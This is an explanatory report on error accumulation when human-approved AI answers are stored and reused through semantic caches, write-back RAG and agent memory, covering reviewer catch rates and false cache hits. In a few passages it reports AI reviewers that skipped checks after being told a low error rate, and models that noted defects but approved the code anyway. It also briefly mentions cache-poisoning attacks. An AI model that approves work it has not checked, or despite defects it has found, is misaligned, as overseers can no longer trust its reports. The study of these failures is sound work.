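# Error accumulation when human-reviewed AI answers are stored and reused as sources

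## How reviewed AI answers become sources for later answers

Many organisations use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft answers to questions from customers, staff or the public. Often a person checks each draft before anyone relies on it. A growing number of organisations then save the approved answer. When a similar question comes in, they send the saved answer again or give it to the model as a source for a new one.

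An *answer base* is the store of approved AI-written answers that a system serves again or retrieves from. An *original source* is a document that does not derive from the system's own answers, such as a law, a manual or a measurement. A mistake that a reviewer misses ordinarily affects one answer, but if that answer goes into the answer base, later answers can draw on the mistake, possibly for years. An answer that was correct when approved can mislead people in the same way once the facts have changed. Whether such errors accumulate or level off depends a good deal on how the system is designed.

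### How a model answers from retrieved text

A language model stores facts from its training in its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Weights are poorly suited to storing an employer's leave policy, which may never have appeared in the training text and may have changed since. So developers commonly fetch relevant passages when a user asks a question and have the model write its answer from them, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into a retriever, which finds passages; a generator, which is the language model; and a knowledge base, which holds the passages.

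The generator can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, which must also hold the question and instructions. A whole document collection rarely fits, and irrelevant text costs money and can make the model's answers less accurate, so the retriever passes on only a few passages; Lu and colleagues used five.

To choose them, the system relies on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists are long, often 768 or 1,024 numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow, and compare two texts by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, define for two embeddings a and b as

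sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. For example, for the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. *Similarity search* computes the embedding of a new question and looks for the stored embeddings that score highest against it.

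The score measures how close a passage is to the question in topic and meaning, not whether the passage is true. An incorrect passage about parental leave can score as high on a parental leave question as a correct one.

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for questions about UK government guidance, is a typical system that retrieves sources before answering. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the developers filter pages to favour authoritative and current ones, then split each page into sections along its headings. Similarity search finds sections that match the question, and a second step ranks the more current and relevant ones higher. The model receives those sections with instructions to answer only from them. Everything it retrieves is published guidance, so a bad answer cannot be retrieved as a source for a later one. Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional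 RAG*, calls systems of this kind "read-only". *Write-back* means adding a system's own answers to the store it retrieves from, which allows a bad answer to become a source.

### From question to stored source

Take an imaginary benefits helpdesk at a large British employer. In April 2025 an employee asks how unpaid parental leave works and whether she can take it a day at a time. The system retrieves some passages and the model drafts a reply:

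- You can take up to 18 weeks for each child until the child turns 18, and at most four weeks a year for each child.
- You must take the leave in whole weeks.
- You qualify once you have worked here for more than a year.
- You must give 21 days' notice.

A benefits officer reads the draft, sees nothing odd and approves it. The system stores the question, the answer and the question's embedding.

The draft is nearly right, but it leaves out two exceptions, and the officer didn't notice. Under the GOV.UK guidance in *Unpaid parental leave*, the rule that parents must take leave in whole weeks does not apply if the child is disabled or if the employer agrees to something else. A father who needs one day for his disabled daughter's hospital appointment will now hear that he has to take a week.

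A month later, somebody asks a similar question. The system finds the stored entry and either sends it unchanged or gives it to the model, which writes a new draft that again mentions whole weeks and leaves out the exception. If a second officer approves the new draft, the answer base contains the same mistake in two wordings.

The law then changes so that, from 6 April 2026, employees qualify from their first day in the job, as an earlier version of *Unpaid parental leave* announced. By July 2026, *Unpaid parental leave* no longer included the one-year condition but still included the exception for disabled children. Nobody at the helpdesk has edited the entry, and it now contains two errors.

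### Three forms of reuse

A *semantic cache* returns a saved answer word for word when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. An ordinary cache needs the same string of characters. A semantic cache compares embeddings, and if the similarity reaches a set threshold it sends the saved answer without calling the language model at all. AWS's *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* gives the example of an IT helpdesk where one person asks how to install the VPN app and another asks for a guide to setting up the company VPN. Both can get the same saved reply. (Large systems often keep vetted answers and automatically saved ones in separate tiers.)

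In RAG with write-back, the saved answer is one of several retrieved passages that the model uses to write a new answer. The context window may also contain original sources, which could help the model improve on the saved answer. But the model can repeat an old error in new wording, which a search for the old sentence won't find.

The third form is *agent memory*. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing code and running tests. Some agents save a record of past work and retrieve it later as an example to follow. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish between saving the record itself, which contains the agent's actions and their results, and saving rules or summaries the agent inferred from it. GitHub (2026) described a working case in its coding assistant Copilot. An agent reviewing a code change sees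 the same version number updated in three files and stores a note that the three must always match. Another agent reads the note the next time somebody edits one of those files. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), memory is attractive because it lets agents adapt without the expense of frequent retraining.

In GitHub's design, agents decide what to save without a person approving each note. Experiments on agent memory are therefore much more relevant to how stored errors spread than to how well people catch them.

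Real products mix these forms. Harper, a database company, has an internal assistant called Harper Eye that answers engineers' questions. The company's founder, Goldberg (2026), describes it in *In 3 Days I Built an AI Ops Assistant* and includes the code in a tutorial, *Build Your Own AI Ops Assistant*. When an engineer clicks "Helpful" under an answer, the system stores the question and answer as a knowledge-base article, with no further review. If a later question scores 0.85 or higher against the stored one, the system returns the stored answer unchanged in under a second, whereas a new answer takes 5 to 15 seconds. If the score is at least 0.70 but below 0.85, the model writes a new answer using the stored one as context. A few weeks of use produced 29 articles.

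Goldberg calls these answers "verified", although the click shows only that one engineer found the answer useful. That may well be the engineer who asked, who presumably did not know the answer a minute earlier. Complaints can remove an article, but the more it has been used, the more complaints that takes. The system deletes an article when it has at least two complaints and complaints make up half of its combined complaints and uses. Every time the system serves an article word for word, that counts as a use, whether or not the reader agreed with the answer. An article with 100 uses therefore needs 43 complaints before the system stops serving it word for word, and 100 before the system deletes it. Goldberg took the absence of degraded articles as a sign that the process was working, but there would also be none if nobody had noticed anything wrong.

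Microsoft offers something similar to contact centres. When a service representative resolves a case, its Customer Knowledge Management Agent compares the case with existing articles. If it finds a gap, it writes a new article from the case notes, emails and conversation summary. It can also process up to 100,000 old cases in one run. Administrators choose the default compliance status for new articles, and can either have staff review the articles or let the agent publish compliant ones as soon as it creates them. Microsoft's Copilot assistant for service staff can then answer from those articles. If Copilot helped resolve the original case, its earlier output can therefore feed into its later answers, possibly without anyone having read the article.

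*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-written data. It happens through changes to the model's weights. In the loop described here, the weights stay fixed and the store of reviewed answers changes. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for agent memory.

### Why organisations do it

The most obvious reasons to reuse stored answers are cost and speed. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, ran 63,796 chatbot questions through a semantic cache. Without the cache, answering the questions cost $49.50 a day and took an average of 4.35 seconds each. With the similarity threshold at 0.75, the cache handled 90% of the questions, the daily cost fell to $6.80 and the average wait fell to 0.51 seconds. About 9% of the cached answers did not correctly answer the user's question. The test questions deliberately included paraphrases, so a helpdesk with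 more varied questions should expect smaller savings.

AWS also lists consistency as an advantage, since two people who ask the same question get the same answer. This matters a lot to a benefits office, where employees compare answers, but it also means that a wrong answer is repeated to everyone who asks that question.

Another factor is a shortage of people who know the subject. Citizens Advice, a charity network that gives free legal and social advice in England and Wales, has too few experienced supervisors for its trainee advisers. Its AI assistant, Caddy, drafts an answer from trusted websites, and a supervisor edits it and marks it thumbs up or thumbs down. In a pilot at six offices, response times fell from 10 minutes to 4, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. The project's next aim was to build a bank of "100% accurate"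 vetted answers that advisers could use without supervisor review.

That plan relies heavily on the thumbs up. Supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's drafts, and Stanford Law School treats this as the share that was correct. The UK government's project page, *Caddy*, more carefully describes it as the share good enough to pass to advisers without revision. Neither figure measures how many wrong drafts supervisors approved, and those drafts would end up in the bank.

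An organisation can save expert time without storing AI drafts. *Expert Answers* (Kong and Thyagarajan, 2025) describes a feature sold by the software company Cleanlab, in which a specialist wrote the right answer once and the system returned it word for word to every matching question. Such an entry is much closer to an original source than a stored AI draft, though it can still go out of date or reach the wrong person.

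Some researchers go further and argue that write-back improves the answers themselves. Lu and colleagues had a model condense retrieved Wikipedia passages into short notes and added the notes to the store. Scores rose in all 48 combinations of method, model and test set, by 2.14 points on average. But they selected which material to condense by using questions with known answers, which a helpdesk doesn't have. They also warn that invented details may enter the store and come back in later retrievals. Chinthala tested a system that stores every answer unchecked. The share of questions for which the store held a close enough match rose from 20% to 71%. That gain is hard to interpret, because a store full of answers to similar questions will contain text close to the next question, whether or not the text is true. Meanwhile, a score for the accuracy and completeness of citations fell from 58%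 to 17%.

### Three kinds of bad entry

The helpdesk's single entry can mislead people in three different ways, and they need different remedies.

The line about whole weeks was *wrong when approved*. A reviewer with the GOV.UK page open could have caught it on the day.

The line about a year's service is in an *outdated entry*, an answer that was correct when approved but no longer is. More care in April 2025 would not have prevented this, because the line was true then. The government's notice *Paternity Leave and Unpaid Parental Leave* listed things for employers to do before 6 April 2026, including updating the staff handbook and any template documents. The list does not mention saved AI answers, so somebody at the helpdesk has to think of updating them.

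The line about 21 days' notice was correct both before and after the change. But suppose an expectant father asks how much notice he must give for his leave, meaning paternity leave. Because the wording is close, the similarity score is high, and the system sends him the entry on parental leave. The standard rule for paternity leave requires him to tell his employer 15 weeks before the expected week of childbirth and give notice again 28 days before the leave starts. If he follows the saved answer, he will give notice too late. This is a *false hit*, a saved answer returned for a question it does not fit. Checking the 21-day line against the law will not reveal it, because the error is in matching the question to the entry. Agents have a similar problem. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that some stored records resemble a new task but are poor examples for it.

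## Which errors human review lets through

The benefits officer in the helpdesk example read a draft with two exceptions missing and approved it. How often that happens depends on two quantities. The *draft error rate* (e) is the share of AI drafts that are wrong even though the model wrote them from correct sources. The *catch rate* (d) is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects. If reviewers introduce no mistakes of their own, the share of approved answers that are wrong is

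e × (1 − d)

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 35% of those. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, reviewers correct 35 of them, and the other 65 go into the answer base, so 6.5% of the approved answers are wrong. If reviewers discard the errors they catch instead of correcting them, the share is 6.7% (65 of 965). Some simulations of agent memory assume that reviewers catch every error, so no wrong answers are stored.

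Most organisations know neither e nor d. They can count how often reviewers change a draft, but that gives only the product e × d. Supervisors of Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, approved 80% of its drafts. If every draft they rejected contained a real error, then e × d is 20%. That is consistent with 22% of drafts being wrong and supervisors catching nearly all of them, which would leave about 2% of final answers wrong. It is also consistent with 40% of drafts being wrong and supervisors catching half, which would leave 20% of final answers wrong.

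Asking users also misses the errors they didn't find. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of those who used AI note-taking software said they find errors in 10–30% of the notes, which is a rough guide to e.

Measuring d requires knowing in advance which drafts are wrong. Researchers usually plant the errors themselves, and an organisation can test its own reviewers the same way.

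### What reviewers catch in experiments

Biro and colleagues ran an experiment close to the helpdesk's situation and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
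- One gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each faulty draft, then, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the reply but left the error in, so an edit does not necessarily mean that the draft was checked. Only one physician corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, which puts d at about one third. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

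This was a simulation with four errors and no real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials, clinicians made little use of AI drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. This suggests that clinicians took more care than in the simulation, but it doesn't show how many errors remained after editing.

Reviewers can also catch many more than one in three errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 88%. With errors that common, a reviewer expects to find one. A clinician checking a note can also often compare it with her memory of the consultation, whereas someone checking an answer about vaccination rules or parental leave has to find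 the source.

Results from programming look more like those of Biro and colleagues. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code that had a hidden defect but passed the task's automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have helped much.

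Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. In one task, for example, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

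The catch rate also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an organisation that measures d on one kind of error can't assume the same d for others.

Outside the laboratory, reviewers seem to be commenting less on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they take effect). By June 2026, human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on those with no detectable AI use, so AI authorship explains only part of the decline. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that reviewers reacted more neutrally or positively to AI-written code than to human code, even though the AI-written code was more redundant.

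### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

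| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They also had the image in front of them, while a benefits officer with the GOV.UK page closed can't see the source. The percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary work because, as Sánchez points out, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

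People defer to human advisers too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. In an answer base, a draft that draws on a stored entry may carry the first officer's approval, and the second officer may then defer to a colleague who never checked the point.

A 20-hour course on AI did not stop physicians from being misled by errors in AI suggestions. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken the course, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

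### Why checking falls when errors are rare

Checking less isn't always careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search that costs time. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

d = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Fixing an error takes R minutes. A missed error costs somebody c minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if the time it can be expected to save is more than a minute. For a draft error rate below

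e* = κ / (c − R)

even the first minute doesn't pay, and the reviewer does best to approve the draft unread. Above that break-even rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(e/e*) minutes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and a missed error costs 600, so the break-even rate is about 0.85%. Putting different draft error rates into these formulas gives:

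| Draft error rate (e) | Best checking time | Catch rate (d) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

As the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a sensible reviewer spends much less time checking, and just as many errors get through. So when a better model lowers e in the leak formula, d should also change.

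The answer depends heavily on c and on who loses that time. If the benefits officer herself loses only 30 minutes to a missed error, her own break-even rate is 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. When 10% of drafts are wrong, checking takes her more time than it saves her, however much the employees lose. Thorough checking can also use up the time the drafts were supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

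Storing an answer justifies more checking, because the same error can reach many people. If 20 people receive it and each case takes up 600 minutes, c is 12,000 and the break-even rate falls to about 0.04%. The best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate then rises from 12 minutes to 27, so an officer who checks a stored answer as briefly as a one-off reply is checking far too little.

A reviewer who trusts the drafts too much lets more errors through. Suppose she believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10%. She checks each draft for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of all drafts are wrong but still get through. She saves around 12 minutes per draft, but after counting the time someone spends dealing with the extra errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious loses only about 7 minutes.

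Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it almost always checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two close to the 4.5% threshold.

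In a separate test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. A reviewer that knew this let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer missed errors only when it had not looked at the lines that exposed them.

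The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who don't usually have the costs written out for them. But people also miss more when errors are rare. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on human monitoring shows that detection declines as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that found this in people searching images for rare items and later in newly trained airport screeners. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians they studied may have missed errors for a similar reason, since most of the drafts they saw were fine.

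Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had involved an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. That second group had only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, although practice may explain part of that.

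### Errors of omission

The error the officer missed was an omission. A reviewer may notice a wrong number just by reading the page, but to notice a missing exception, she has to know or find out that it exists.

The clearest evidence comes from AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it, and had eleven AI set-ups review the papers. The best found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, which a careful reader would ask about. Giving the model the original may not be enough to fix this. In AbsenceBench, a test that Litvak cites, models given both the original and the shortened document were still bad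 at identifying what was missing.

The evidence for people is thinner. *For the record* reports that omissions in clinical notes may be particularly hard to identify. In Biro's experiment, 15 of the 20 physicians didn't flag the missing ketoacidosis warning, but at least 13 also overlooked the misspelled medicine, so the experiment doesn't show that omissions are much harder to catch. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians' corrections to AI-written notes often involve names, doses and test details, all of which are visible in the draft.

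When an AI system misses something, human reviewers may be more likely to miss it than if they had no AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers the AI had not flagged, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors. Still, its result fits the older automation research collected in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which predicts that clinicians won't independently find what the AI leaves out.

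An officer who checks each line of the parental leave draft against the GOV.UK page will find support for every line. To catch the omission reliably, she has to start from the page and check that the draft includes each of its conditions and exceptions. This takes longer, and clicking an approval button doesn't show whether she did it.

### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

An AI reviewer could catch many of the errors that people miss, if the two miss different ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4). Under the same assumption, adding that AI to a reviewer who catches 35% of errors would cut the wrong answers in the opening example from 6.5% to 2.6%.

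Reviewers often miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 code changes to review. The researchers had labeled 55 of the changes wrong, nearly all because they passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes, even at its best setting. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort caught 29 of the 55, and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort caught 27. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 42 together. They caught 34, because 22 of the changes were caught by both. The pair therefore missed 38% of the wrong changes instead of the expected 24%.

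Those figures may overstate the models' errors. For 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Two reviewers who both accepted such a change may have been reasonable to do so.

Pooling worked better in Litvak's study, where combining systems from several companies raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but running the same model three times turned up nothing new. The eleven set-ups produced about 3,600 comments on ten papers. Many of the comments were presumably duplicates, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. If a person has to sort through them, that is another round of review, which may also miss errors.

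A weak checker adds little, and one asked only for a general review may not check much. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models, older than the ones Shen and colleagues used, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures.

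The most worrying case is when the drafter and the checker share a blind spot. If a model wrote a wrong answer because it learned something false in training, a second copy of the model will probably accept the answer. Shen and colleagues report a related problem, in which Opus accepted 71% of the wrong changes when it relied on its memory of the official fix, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder cases may account for some of that difference.

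Using another company's model reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if both models read the same bad source. Suppose the first model drafts an answer from the flawed parental leave entry, and the second model checks the draft against that same entry. The draft will match. To find the missing exception, the checker has to open the original source.

There is a good case for having an AI reviewer replace the human reviewer, rather than back them up, when the task is comparing stated facts with a source. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught every planted error when it looked up all nine figures, and boredom doesn't affect its checking over many drafts. That result doesn't extend to finding omissions or deciding which source applies.

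When human review serves as a backup to the AI, the order of work probably matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Together with the breast-screening result, this suggests that reviewers should finish their own check before seeing the AI's comments, because otherwise they may look mainly at the parts the AI commented on.

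### What an approval should record

AI reviews can also fail in ways that an "approved" result doesn't show. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had one company's AI review work by another company's AI. The reviewer raised a material problem in 8 of 20 cases. But Xu and Chen also found that their system had passed work when the reviewer had received only part of it, and had counted a review as complete when the reviewing program had ended with an error.

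Reviewers sometimes notice a problem and approve anyway. Shen and colleagues' models accepted a wrong change 290 times, and in 111 of those cases their comments identified the defect. A system that keeps the verdict but discards the comments loses that warning.

A *provenance record* is a record of which sources, model and reviewer an entry came from. For the parental leave answer, a useful one would contain the following:

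- the model that wrote the draft and the passages it used
- the name of the officer who approved it, and the date
- the page she compared it with, and the version of that page
- what she checked, for example the 18-week limit and the notice period
- what she did not check, for example whether any exceptions were missing
- any doubts that she or an AI reviewer raised.

With this record, the next officer can see that nobody has looked for exceptions and can spend her time looking for them. When the law changes, she can search for every entry that someone checked against the old page. If the first officer compared the draft only with another stored answer, the record will show that nobody has checked it against an original source.

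## Matching a stored answer to the wrong question

A benefits officer approves an answer as a reply to a particular question. Suppose a full-time employee asks the helpdesk, "How many days' holiday do I get?" The draft says 28 days a year, including bank holidays. That is the legal minimum for someone who works five days a week, and this employer gives no more, so the officer rightly approves it. A week later, a colleague who works three days a week types the same question. The system finds an exact match and sends her the saved answer, but her entitlement is only 16.8 days (5.6 weeks of three days each).

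A stored answer can be matched to the wrong question even when the draft was correct, the review was sound and the entry is still up to date. Neither the draft error rate nor the catch rate includes these false hits, because both assess answers only against their original questions.

### The similarity threshold

A basic semantic cache serves a saved answer if

sim(q, h) ≥ τ

where q is the new question, h is the closest stored question and τ (tau) is the threshold, which the operator sets. A low threshold produces more false hits, while a high one makes the model answer many questions that a saved answer would have fitted.

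Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured this trade-off on 60,000 chatbot prompts, many of them paraphrases written by a model, and 150,000 web searches. The percentages are shares of all requests:

| Threshold | Chatbot prompts answered from cache | Answered wrongly | Searches answered from cache | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
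| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

The true error rates are lower, because the test data sometimes labelled a match as wrong when the two questions differed only in word order. After a person checked a sample, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that more than 80% of the "wrong" matches at 0.97 or above were fine to reuse. That would lower the error rate for chatbot prompts at 0.97 from 5.2% to about 1%.

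No single similarity threshold works well for every question. "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" score as highly similar but need different answers. "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?" can share an answer, yet Singh and colleagues note that such a pair can fall below a cautious threshold. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, and that the best threshold varies a lot between stored questions.

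Questions that need different answers often differ in only one small detail. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, describe a system that answers business questions at PayPal. They report that a question about the first quarter of 2024 and one about the first quarter of 2025 often score above 0.95 for similarity, as do questions about revenue growth and revenue decline.

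A higher threshold reduces the number of hits, but the remaining hits aren't always more reliable. *InstCache* (2024) reports that with one small embedding model, about 30% of hits were mismatched at a threshold of 0.9 and 34% at 0.95, as judged by another AI model. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* that an embedding model can rank matches well and still be hard to use with a fixed threshold.

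Users notice some false hits. *PerCache* (2026) describes a trial in which someone asked for the title of a professor's talk and got the time and place of the seminar. The user could see at once that this was the wrong answer. The part-time employee can't see that hers is wrong, because "28 days" is the kind of answer she expected.

### Extending vetted answers to new wordings

In February 2026, Singh and colleagues at Apple proposed a policy called Krites for *tiered caches*, which keep vetted answers apart from the rest. The first tier is read-only and holds answers to common questions, prepared in advance by a larger model, human reviewers or both. The second tier fills during use with answers the model writes, which usually get less vetting. The system searches the first tier, then the second, and calls the model if neither has a close enough match.

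With a strict threshold, many rewordings of a common question miss its vetted answer. Krites deals with these near misses in the background:

1. The user gets an answer in the usual way, from the second tier or the model.
2. A judge, which is another language model, then looks at the new question, the vetted question and the vetted answer, and decides whether the answer fits the new question.
3. If the judge approves, the system saves the vetted answer in the second tier under the new question, replacing any answer already saved there.
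4. The next person who asks that question, or one very close to it, gets the vetted answer.

Users don't have to wait for the judge. In simulations, Krites raised the share of requests that received a vetted answer from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for searches. The total share answered from the cache stayed the same, so Krites improves the answers people get but doesn't save more model calls.

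These gains assume a perfect judge. The simulation used an *oracle*, which approved a match exactly when the test data labelled the two questions equivalent. Singh and colleagues separately tested a real judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed with human verdicts on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 5%. On a different set of borderline pairs, Xin and Abouelseoud found that a language model and a person gave the same yes-or-no verdict only 71% of the time. The person considered many of those answers partly reusable, which may explain some of the gap.

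Suppose another part-time employee asks, "How much holiday do I get if I work three days a week?" The similarity to the stored question is 0.88, below the threshold, so the model writes a new answer and correctly gives 16.8 days. In the background, the judge wrongly approves the vetted 28-day answer for the new question. The system saves that answer under the new question, in place of the correct one. When the next person asks the same question, it matches exactly and the system returns 28 days.

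The officer approved 28 days for a full-time employee, but nobody approved it for a three-day week. The entry now contains a vetted answer, though, and Singh and colleagues suggest marking such entries as coming from the vetted tier. The new pairing therefore appears to have been reviewed when it wasn't. To prevent this, a provenance record needs to include the question the officer saw and who or what approved each later pairing.

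Singh and colleagues argue that the extra errors are at most the judge's false-approval rate times the share of requests answered by these new pairings. That share was 11.2% for chatbot prompts, so a 5% rate would give wrong answers to about 0.6% of all requests. But the rate in this calculation should be the share of *approvals* that are wrong, which can be much higher than the share of all judged pairs that are wrongly approved. Suppose 100 of 1,000 judged pairs truly match. If the judge approves all 100 and 45 of the others, it has wrongly approved only 4.5% of the pairs, but 31% of its approvals are wrong.

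Attackers can also cause false hits deliberately. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which someone submits questions written so that other users get the wrong saved answers.

### Checking a match before serving it

Singh and colleagues ran the judge in the background because they expected that checking each borderline answer before serving it would slow the system down. Xin and Abouelseoud tested checking first, which is called *synchronous verification*. Their system served a saved answer directly if its match score was 0.97 or above. It sent lower-scoring matches to a verifier if they met a minimum score, set between 0.80 and 0.95. Below that minimum, the model answered the question itself. The verifier was a small model that read the new question and the saved answer together and scored the answer's relevance.

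At the same error rate, a perfect verifier would have raised the share of chatbot prompts answered from the cache by up to 21 percentage points over a plain threshold, and the share of searches by up to 28. An off-the-shelf verifier gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on chatbot prompts. On searches, it did worse than a plain threshold in five of six settings and tied in the other.

Depending on the settings, 21% to 50% of the answers that the verifier approved for searches were wrong, and 33% to 74% of those it rejected would have been fine. Wrong approvals are worse because they mislead somebody, while a wrong rejection only adds a model call. Labelling errors probably inflate the false-approval figures, since a person who checked 25 borderline search matches that had been labelled as wrong found 10 of them reusable.

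The checks added little delay. Each took about 33 milliseconds, and because many requests didn't need one, the average delay was at most 19 milliseconds per request. Xin and Abouelseoud did not time a full-size language model as the verifier, which would probably be slower.

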